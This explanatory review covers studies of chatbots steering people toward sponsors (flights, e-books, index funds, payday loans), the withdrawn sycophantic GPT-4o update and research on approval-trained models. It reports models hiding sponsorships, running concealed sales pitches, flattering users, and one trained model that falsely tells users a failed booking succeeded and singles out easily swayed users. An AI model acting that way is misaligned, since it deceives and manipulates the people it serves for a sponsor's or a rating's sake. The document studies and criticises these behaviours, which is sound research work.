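Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,300 and the other costs $600. The extra $700 is a tenth of the wealth of a customer with $7,000, so the customer term is −0.1. For a customer with $70,000, it is −0.01. The website earns $260 from a 20% commission. Because shares of wealth and dollars are on very different scales, the researchers divided each term by its standard deviation and let the baseline account for the averages.

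The formula uses a baseline in log-odds, but the paper's results table lists it as a probability, as the entry for Claude 4.5 Opus shows. Its baseline and its average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the regression predicts the choices, are both 0.00. Log-odds of zero would mean a coin flip, which would give a log-likelihood of about −0.69. A log-likelihood of zero means that the regression predicted every choice with certainty, as it could if Claude never recommended the sponsored flight. The appendix also lists very similar baselines for a second version of the regression and labels them as probabilities.

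For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the table gives a baseline of 0.33, *β* = 0.81 and *γ* = 0.35. The log-odds of 0.33 are ln(0.33/0.67), or −0.71. If the extra cost hurts the customer by one standard deviation more than average, the log-odds fall to −0.71 − 0.81 = −1.52, and the probability drops from 33% to 18%. If instead the commission is one standard deviation above average, the log-odds rise to −0.36 and the probability to 41%. Both changes together give 24%. When GPT-5.1 answers without reasoning, its baseline is 93%, and the same harm to the customer lowers it only to 86%.

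Most models responded to the customer's utility, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. In the replication, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 chose the sponsored flight by at most 7 points. That is not very reassuring, because the baselines were usually high, and a website doesn't need to promise the model's owner a large commission if one sentence naming the sponsors is enough. The regression weights are rough estimates, since the regression explained little of the variation in most models' choices. Models such as Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always chose the sponsored flight, so their choices had almost no variation to explain.

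Wu and colleagues also tested the models with customers who could not afford the sponsored flight. When the customer had enough for only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When the customer could afford neither, the average was 31.5%.

### When the customer has already chosen

In the second experiment, the customer asks to book a flight with the cheaper airline, which they name. The assistant doesn't need to mention the sponsored flight, but every model did so at least some of the time. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the paper's text gives rates of 28% for poorer customers and 50% for richer ones, but its table gives 56% and 69% with reasoning, and 82% and 90% without. The figures used here come from the table.

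Wu and colleagues used a language model to judge the replies and found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. The models instead favored the sponsor by what they emphasized and left out. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favorably in at least 93% of the replies that mentioned it. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an impartial assistant would have favored them at most half the time, and less often after considering price.

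Few recent models hid the price. On average, models hid it in 21% of cases, but much of that came from older models such as GPT-3.5, which hid it in 92%. Models failed to disclose the sponsorship much more often, in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever praised the sponsored flight, but it almost never mentioned the sponsorship either.

The paper calls this concealment, but it measured only whether the model left out the sponsorship. The system prompt did not tell the model to hide it, and, as View from the Wing points out, the customer didn't ask about it. The omission still matters because customers who don't know that an airline is paying have no reason to discount the advice.

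The measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship also depends heavily on which model judges the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies. GPT-4o found an undisclosed sponsorship in 33% of them, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b found one in only 5%.

### Homework help and payday loans

In the third experiment, which didn't involve flights, the system prompt asked the assistant to promote certain companies when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". In one version, the sponsors were three study services and the user wanted help with a math problem. Every model tried to solve the problem itself, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted a sponsor in 47% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

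In the other version, the sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The user might be a few hundred dollars short on rent, or unable to pay for a younger brother's insulin. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders in at least 60% of replies, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next always did so when using little or no reasoning. The tenth model, Claude 4.5 Opus, recommended them in at most 1%.

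These results are harder to excuse than the flight recommendations. A model that recommended the expensive flight was at least doing what the website's operator wanted. Here the instruction applied only when promotion was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model could follow it without ever mentioning a payday lender. Claude's results show that a model can make that distinction.

The replication found even higher rates, with 96% for its ten open-weight models and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But it counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", including replies that warned against one. Maier and colleagues inspected 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because the true rate could be as high as about 10% even if none of them contained an error. A stricter count would probably still support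 the finding, though the exact percentages might change.

### The replication and the request for a table

The replication also found that models recommended sponsored flights, but less often. Its ten open-weight models did so 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. Only three of all twelve models tested exceeded 50%, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. The two studies tested mostly different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but it is less certain that most models usually recommend the sponsored flight than that most often do.

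Those rates depend on which judge scores the replies and what it is allowed to read. GPT-4o gave the 46.9% figure, while two other judges scored the same replies at 65% and 71%. In an early attempt, Maier and colleagues let the judge read the models' private reasoning. The judge found the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the models had disclosed the sponsorship to the customer, so the measured rate of concealment was only 3%.

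Their baseline for GPT-3.5 is 17 percentage points below the original's, although they also report that the two match closely. They compare their 0.81 with the original's 0.86 as if both were log-odds, but the original's figure is a probability of 86%. Log-odds of 0.81 correspond to a probability of 69%. The two regressions also measured wealth differently, so an exact match was unlikely.

In the most useful part of the replication, Maier and colleagues tested what customers can do for themselves. They kept the sponsorship instruction and added one of four short requests to the customer's message.

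| Request added by the customer | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

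The request for a table, which also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, practically eliminated sponsored recommendations in no more than thirty tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The table may not have been the main reason, because the instruction to pick the cheapest flight worked nearly as well without it. When customers say they want the lowest price, the model doesn't have to guess what is good for them. People who also care about legroom or baggage would find it harder to write such a simple rule, and nobody has shown that a table alone would protect them.

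The customer also has to suspect a problem to make such a request. Maier and colleagues tested the requests only on flights, so their loan results show how models behave without them, not whether they work. Asking for the cheapest option wouldn't help much if every option were a payday loan. The researchers argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to comparison-shop, and that only better safety training would help.

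### From an instructed test to real websites

View from the Wing mainly objects that the experiments only show that models follow instructions. Wu and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that their prompts merely encouraged the models to recommend sponsors, so a model that declined was showing its own priorities, not disobeying. Both are partly right. "Please prioritize" is a fairly clear request from an employer, even if it leaves some room for judgment. The main test also made the model name a single flight, whereas a human agent with the same instructions could have shown the sponsored flight first and pointed out that the other cost half as much. But the wide differences between models, and the loan results in particular, show that the models were doing more than following instructions.

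The results apply more directly to travel websites that pay to use a model and write their own system prompts than to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The tests do not show that these chatbots steer ordinary users towards sponsors. OpenAI says a separate system selects ChatGPT's ads, and ChatGPT is not known to have a sponsorship instruction like the one in the flight test. The tests also can't show how many travel websites add such an instruction.

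None of the flight tests removed the sponsorship instruction, so they lack a neutral baseline like the one Petrova and Burden used for supplements. Even without sponsors, models can favor an option because of its place in a list. *PriceBench* (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels. With random variation turned off, five of the models favored the first hotel so strongly that list order decided 88–100% of their bookings. If the flights were listed in random order, a model like that would recommend the sponsored one about half the time for no commercial reason. This can't account for Grok's 83%, but it makes rates near 50% harder to interpret. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models that weren't instructed to persuade described sponsored and unsponsored books alike, so sponsorship without a sales instruction may also have little effect on how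 models describe products.

The role the prompt gives the model also matters. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks such as shopping, were less likely to choose an item labeled "Sponsored". In one of these experiments, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that this effect was weaker when the agents' instructions said they worked for a booking platform. In Wu and colleagues' flight tests, the model always worked for the website. A traveler's own assistant might therefore recommend sponsored flights less often on the same website, though it would need to know which flights were sponsored.

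A traveler also loses nothing from a recommendation until they act on it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that none of these studies uses a model's choice of product to measure what a person gains or loses.

The leading companies have since replaced the models in these tests with newer ones, which need to be tested themselves because newer models do not always handle sponsors better. In Wu and colleagues' results, more advanced Claude and Gemini models treated customers considerably better than their predecessors and GPT models improved modestly, but Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models got worse.

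### Ads that arrive through an assistant's tools

A sponsor can also reach a model without the cooperation of the company that runs the assistant. Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. When a traveler's assistant requests fares from a flight-search tool, the tool's operator can include a paid item in the text sent back. The model receives that item with the other results and may include it in its answer, with or without the sponsorship label.

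In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common ads for agents were. Of 101,363 publicly accessible MCP servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. Among tools that users download and run themselves, the figure was 52 out of 122,656. Such ads are therefore still rare, although the researchers found 173 advertising networks that offer to place them in tools or chatbots. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not examine tools that require a login. They also counted every server equally, even though one popular shopping tool could expose more people to ads than hundreds of obscure ones, so their counts can't show how often people encounter these ads.

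Most of the ads the researchers could classify were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if the user buys something. Such a link does not necessarily distort an answer, since the operator may have attached it to a result the tool would have returned anyway. Paid items that an operator adds to the results are more worrying because they can change the model's options. The researchers found only 197 of these, on nine servers.

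Disclosure was poor for both kinds. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave none of the five details the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About 65% of the links hid their destination. If agents do avoid items labelled "Sponsored", an operator that labels its ads honestly will lose business to one that doesn't.

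To fix this, Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard field to MCP that identifies each paid item, its advertiser and where its link leads. The user's app would display this information next to the item, whatever the model wrote about it. Ad networks could not solve the problem by agreeing on a common label, because the tools' operators insert at least half of the ads themselves. The proposal relies on operators to declare their ads truthfully, but an app could check the declarations against the affiliate codes and redirects in the links.

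## Whether chatbots can steer buyers unnoticed: the eBook experiments

A sponsor benefits from a model's recommendation only if the customer follows it. The customers in the flight-booking tests were imaginary, so Wu and colleagues could measure only what the models recommended. In early 2026, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University had real people choose books with a sponsored chatbot, and they reported the results that April in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. When the chatbot was told to promote certain books, 61% of people chose one of them, about three times the share expected by chance. Fewer than a quarter said they had noticed any bias.

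### One book in five

The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books at least once a week. Each participant chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 well-liked Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it after the study. Delivery later fell through, so the researchers paid participants the price of the book instead. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable comparisons afterwards.

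Participants typed in what they wanted to read, and the software returned matching books. It had randomly marked one in five of them as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. Because the marking was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others and suited the request equally well. Without any promotion, people would therefore have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time, however carefully they chose.

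The first experiment, in January, compared three versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The second was a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The third was the same chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The second experiment, in February, added two variations on the persuasive chatbot. One warned participants that it would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". The other had instructions to hide what it was doing.

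| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect. The 22.4% for search is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The chatbot that only listed the sponsored book first did slightly better than chance, but not significantly better than search. The true difference between chat and search could be anywhere from 4 points in search's favor to 13 in chat's. Persuasion added another 34 points. If the sales pitch put nobody off, it changed the choice of nearly half the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored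 book (34.4 out of 73.2).

The two chat versions also differed in where the book descriptions came from. Without persuasion, the app displayed the catalog's descriptions, whereas the persuasive models wrote their own. This probably doesn't explain the result, because a model with no reason to favor the sponsored book would not have written about it more warmly than the rest. But it does weaken another of the paper's findings, that models without a sales instruction described sponsored and unsponsored books alike. Because those descriptions came from the catalog and the system prompt included an instruction to ignore sponsorship, the finding is weak evidence of what a model would write if it knew about a sponsor but had no instruction to sell.

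The persuasive models were told to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books and not to be afraid of being explicit. They were also told that participants had consented to being deceived. A real shop could claim the same, truthfully or not, but models might be less likely to mislead people without that assurance. The 61% is best read as what the models can achieve when told to push hard.

Salvi and colleagues used five models and report no significant differences between them, but in the persuasion version the share of people choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the experiment could have missed quite large differences. With concealed persuasion, 29% of people using DeepSeek v3.2 chose a sponsored book, which is not clearly above chance.

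### How the models sold the books

To see how the models promoted sponsored books, the researchers had three other models check every book description for eleven sales techniques, and counted a technique only when all three found it. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of rival books. Claims that a book suited the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Claims that contradicted the catalog were rare, appearing only 3 points more often for sponsored books.

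The models also described unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 percentage points more common for these books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. A chatbot could steer a buyer this way without saying anything false. Someone who asks for a slow-burning mystery might read a paragraph on why one book is perfect for them, followed by a dull sentence on each of the other four and a remark that one of them isn't for everybody.

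Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model gave more caveats about rival books or described them more flatly. These two techniques were more strongly associated with sponsored choices than any others, including appeals to the reader's tastes. The associations may not be causal, because the models chose their techniques during the conversation. An undecided reader might have prompted more caveats and also have been easier to sway. The analysis also revealed little about superlatives, because the models used them for nearly every sponsored book.

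The concealment instruction was to avoid suspicion and keep the descriptions similar in length. Models given this instruction wrote more about the rival books and appealed less to readers' tastes, and the imaginary sponsor's sales fell by about a third. The share of people who noticed bias also fell, to 14.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the share in the versions without persuasion.

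### What buyers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books they thought the system had favored. Their detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored, so someone who marked four books, three of them sponsored, scored 75%. Everyone who said no scored zero.

The average score therefore combines the ability to notice bias with the ability to identify the sponsored books. In the persuasion version, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they marked were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9% in the table. The score is low because most people noticed no bias. Those who did notice it were usually right about which books were sponsored.

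Counting "no" as zero is the biggest problem in the labelled version. About 60% of those participants reported no bias, despite reading the warning and seeing the labels. The researchers conclude that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted books, but they never asked these people to identify them. Someone who sees a "Sponsored" label may decide that the chatbot is open about its promotion and therefore not biased. The researchers suggest something similar. The 35.1% is probably well below the share of people who knew which books were sponsored.

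Some of the reports of bias were also mistaken. On the search page, 11.7% of people reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they marked were sponsored, little better than guessing. About as many people reported bias in the chat version without persuasion, and adding persuasion made only about one more person in nine suspicious.

An earlier experiment helps explain why so few people object. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), first circulated as *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people everyday tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. Participants used a chatbot with no ads, one that worked products into its replies, or one that also added a small "Sponsored" link. The researchers told them the study was about the chatbot's personality.

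Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One said the chatbot had mentioned Marvel in a story but hadn't seemed to be trying to make them like Marvel. Participants found replies with unlabelled ads more credible and helpful than replies without ads, especially when the chatbot used GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models. Each combination of model and chatbot had only about thirty participants, so the ratings are rough. Tang and Shin (2026) write in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that the ads influenced people's choices, but their evidence is what participants said about themselves, which is weaker than the book choices that Salvi and his colleagues observed.

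### Whether buyers were worse off

A reader who chooses one good thriller over another may have lost nothing. To measure how much people valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in exchange for the book. Of those who used the search page, 33.1% kept the book, compared with 37.6% in the persuasion version, and none of the differences between the five versions was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models had created genuine conviction.

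The test is too coarse to show that nobody lost out. It measures only whether a participant valued a book at more than a dollar, so it would not detect a drop in value from $7 to $3. Participants also took it minutes after the sales pitch, before they had started reading. About two thirds of them preferred a dollar to a book that would have cost them several dollars. People who cared so little about their choice had little reason to resist a recommendation, so the same pitch might work less well for a laptop or a mortgage.

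The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. In the persuasion version, 26 people switched from keeping their book to taking the dollar and five switched the other way, so the share keeping their book fell by 5.2 percentage points. On the search page, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The shares were then almost identical, at 32.4% and 31.8%. The pitch may have made the books seem slightly more valuable, or people may have resented the manipulation.

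The experiment doesn't establish that readers were harmed, but the chatbot's advice was still distorted because it buried suitable books to benefit a sponsor. Choosing the sponsored books at random also kept any harm small. Real sponsors, by contrast, gain most from promoting high-margin products, which may be worse value for the buyer.

Measuring harm requires a choice with a wrong answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, created one with two imaginary index funds. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose a fund. Both funds tracked the same index, but Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. If someone invests *x* units per period, and *G* stands for the effect of the index over all six periods, they end up with

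Fund A: 0.91(*x* − 2)*G*

Fund B: 0.97(*x* − 6)*G*

Since *G* is the same for both funds, the better choice doesn't depend on what the market does. Fund A is better if *x* is below about 66.7, and Fund B above that. Someone who invests all 100 units gets 89.18*G* from Fund A and 91.18*G* from Fund B, so Fund B is better for them whatever their attitude to risk.

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. Others used a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Of these participants, 87.2% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, compared with 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. In a separate check without the sales instruction, the same model identified the better fund 99% of the time.

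The chatbot also swayed people who were good at the task. Among participants who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only 48.4% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Human advisers working for a commission were less effective. When they promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of all their clients still chose correctly. With professional financial advisers, the figure fell to 38.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the chatbot's overall result, though the researchers tested only a small group of these advisers.

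Under the experiment's payment formula, someone who invested all 100 units and chose the wrong fund lost only about six pence on average. Participants therefore had little reason to work through the fees, and might be more careful with their pensions. But the same 2.2% loss on a £200,000 pension would be about £4,400, and people may not realize they have lost it. Participants rated their satisfaction with the chatbot's advice at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, not far below the 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

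Shoppers may also pay more when a chatbot has no instructions to sell. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used ordinary search. A version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards expensive items raised spending the most, by more than a euro. The items chatbot users bought had no better customer ratings, and these users trusted their chatbots less than search users trusted their search tool.

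Zac and Gal attribute the result to Amazon's search favoring best sellers and chatbots favoring well-known brands, which often cost more. Customer ratings are a crude measure of quality, and some shoppers may have been happy to pay for a brand they knew, so the case for harm is weaker than in the fund experiment. But the result is another reason to compare sponsored chatbots with an unsponsored one as well as with a search page.

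### What labels and warnings changed

In the book experiment, 55.5% of people who saw the warning and label chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect, since the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others because the two groups took part in different experiments, about three weeks apart. Even a 15-point reduction would have left the sponsored share at about 46%, far above the 26.8% in the chat that used placement without persuasion.

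The label probably did so little because it identified the sponsored book without correcting the advice. The models used much the same sales techniques with and without it. Readers could see that one book was sponsored, but they were not told that the chatbot had instructions to make it sound better than the other four. If the chatbot sells the sponsored book by talking down its rivals, a label on that book doesn't warn readers that the rivals are being described unfairly. This is a problem for US advertising law, which focuses mainly on whether people can recognize an ad.

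A label has even less effect when people overlook it. In *Ads that Talk Back*, about half the people who had the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and only three or four clicked it. More of them asked the chatbot why it was showing ads, or told it to stop. Participants who had the link still trusted the chatbot less, so disclosure can affect people's opinion of an assistant, but the book experiment suggests it may not affect what they buy very much.

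Greubel and colleagues tested a different kind of disclosure. They told some participants that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. The disclosure made no detectable difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of participants who saw the disclosure chose correctly, compared with 34.4% of those who didn't. But the researchers didn't say which fund earned the bonus, so even participants who suspected bias couldn't tell whether to follow the advice or do the opposite. A notice that named the fund might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test one.

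Tang and Shin suggest that users look for disclosure text, unfamiliar brands and sudden changes in tone. These signs could help users spot a clumsy product placement, but they would help less against a chatbot that recommends a famous book and adds a mild caveat to each competing book.

Greubel and colleagues propose that when two financial products offer the same benefits but one always pays less, a firm should not recommend that one unless it can document why the particular client needs it. A regulator could check this without having to prove that the chatbot manipulated anyone. The rule would have blocked recommendations of the worse fund in their experiment, but it would not have protected the book buyers, because nobody can show that one thriller is strictly worse than another.

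## Training for user approval: the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A chatbot can also give distorted advice when nobody has told it to sell anything. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a version that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It started withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI published two accounts, a short one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both are unusually frank for a company writing about its own product, but neither includes data that would let outsiders check the explanation.

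### What OpenAI changed and why its tests missed the problem

OpenAI wanted the April update to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

One change in the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In feedback training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals that cover, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

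OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly in emphasis. In the first, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it blames several changes together and calls this an early assessment. OpenAI does not report in either account how much weight it gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or how the model behaved without them. The ratings are therefore a likely cause, but OpenAI has not shown how much of the flattery they account for.

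Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of their reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

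The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured whether the model pleased users. The new reward signal had trained the model to do that, so it should have done well in the test.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday it found that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about a day. OpenAI wrote in May that the update had flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

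### How a false answer can earn more reward

Suppose someone tells an assistant that glucosamine cured their knee pain and asks whether it really works. The model produces two candidate answers. One congratulates the user on finding the right remedy, while the other explains that the evidence is weak and the pain may have eased by itself. Assume the second is correct and that 100 users see each answer. The numbers below are invented.

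| | Flattering but false | Correct but unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 60 | 35 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 25 |
| No rating | 30 | 40 |
| Average approval, *A* | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Score from the quality signal, *Q* | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Average approval counts a thumbs-up as 1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no rating as 0. The quality signal prefers the correct answer, but it is imperfect and gives the false one some credit for being clear and friendly. If approval has weight *w*, the expected reward is

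*R* = (1 − *w*)*Q* + *wA*.

With no weight on approval, the correct answer scores 0.90 and the false answer 0.60. Equal weights lower these scores to 0.50 and 0.55, which puts the false answer ahead. The ranking reverses when *w* passes about 0.43, so a provider could increase the weight several times without visible problems and then get a noticeably worse model from one more small increase.

Training then makes answers like the one users preferred more likely. Over many conversations, the model may learn a general habit of agreeing with people, which carries over to questions about money or medicine. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the users are honestly rating an answer that pleased them.

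People ask questions because they don't know the answers, so they may not recognize a false one. In the example with equal weights, the two answers would tie if just five more users in a hundred recognized the falsehood and changed their thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. Accuracy therefore suffers most on subjects where users are least able to judge it.

Rewarding continued use has a similar effect. A provider could train on whether users return the next day instead of on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or leave the training alone and release whichever version people use more. Someone whose knees still hurt a year later might stop trusting the assistant, but a measurement taken after a day or a week will not include that loss of trust.

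### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is rewarded only for user approval. The starting point was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In most tests, a copy of the same model played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

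Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

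In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. This behavior would barely change an average over all users. Existing sycophancy tests also missed it, because the model scored the same before and after training.

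Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

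The researchers designed simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects a model during training, but not how common the feedback is among real users. The 2% result makes this limitation less serious if a real assistant can pick up similar clues about who is easily persuaded.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win competitions rather than approval of their answers. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A simulated audience of twenty people chose between pairs of texts, and each model learned from the winners. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false claims and other problems.

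The table shows the results of the second version. The first column of numbers shows how far the trained model's win rate against the same model before training exceeded 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
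| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rate on social media, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell. It also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. For Llama's sales pitches, the 14% increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

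When El and Zou described the audience using traits such as age and income instead of biographies, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not. Competition can evidently make models less truthful, but the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience.

People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Success with a simulated audience can therefore carry over to real people. But the false claims may not be why people chose the pitches, since GPT-4o found none in most of them.

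### Why people return to flattering advice

People's liking for flattery made the problem with the GPT-4o update harder to catch. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people tend to prefer flattery even when it makes them less willing to settle a quarrel.

They first measured how often eleven models sided with users. On general questions about personal problems, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Commenters had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models had to choose one of two verdicts, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, so a model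 that guessed at random would also have sided with about half the writers.

The tested version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so the April update can't have caused its flattery. This also means that restoring an earlier version would not necessarily have solved the problem.

In the most realistic of three experiments on people, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people whose actions it treated as justified rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

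In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. This is further evidence that a label may change what people think of a source without changing what they do with its advice.

None of these experiments included a neutral chatbot. Participants talked either to one that took their side or to one that condemned them, sometimes perhaps unfairly. So the results don't establish that people prefer flattery to balanced advice, the choice that matters most to a provider. Quarrels between friends rarely have a verifiable answer, so the clearest sign of distortion is that the flattering replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

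### Friendly chatbots that praise their makers

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, most released in 2024, for behavior that might serve the provider more directly. It used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulation. Three of the tested models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged the answers. One kind of manipulation, "user retention", meant trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Another, "brand bias", meant making the model's own company or products look better, for instance when a user asked for a ranking of chatbots.

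| Model | User retention | Brand bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 26% |
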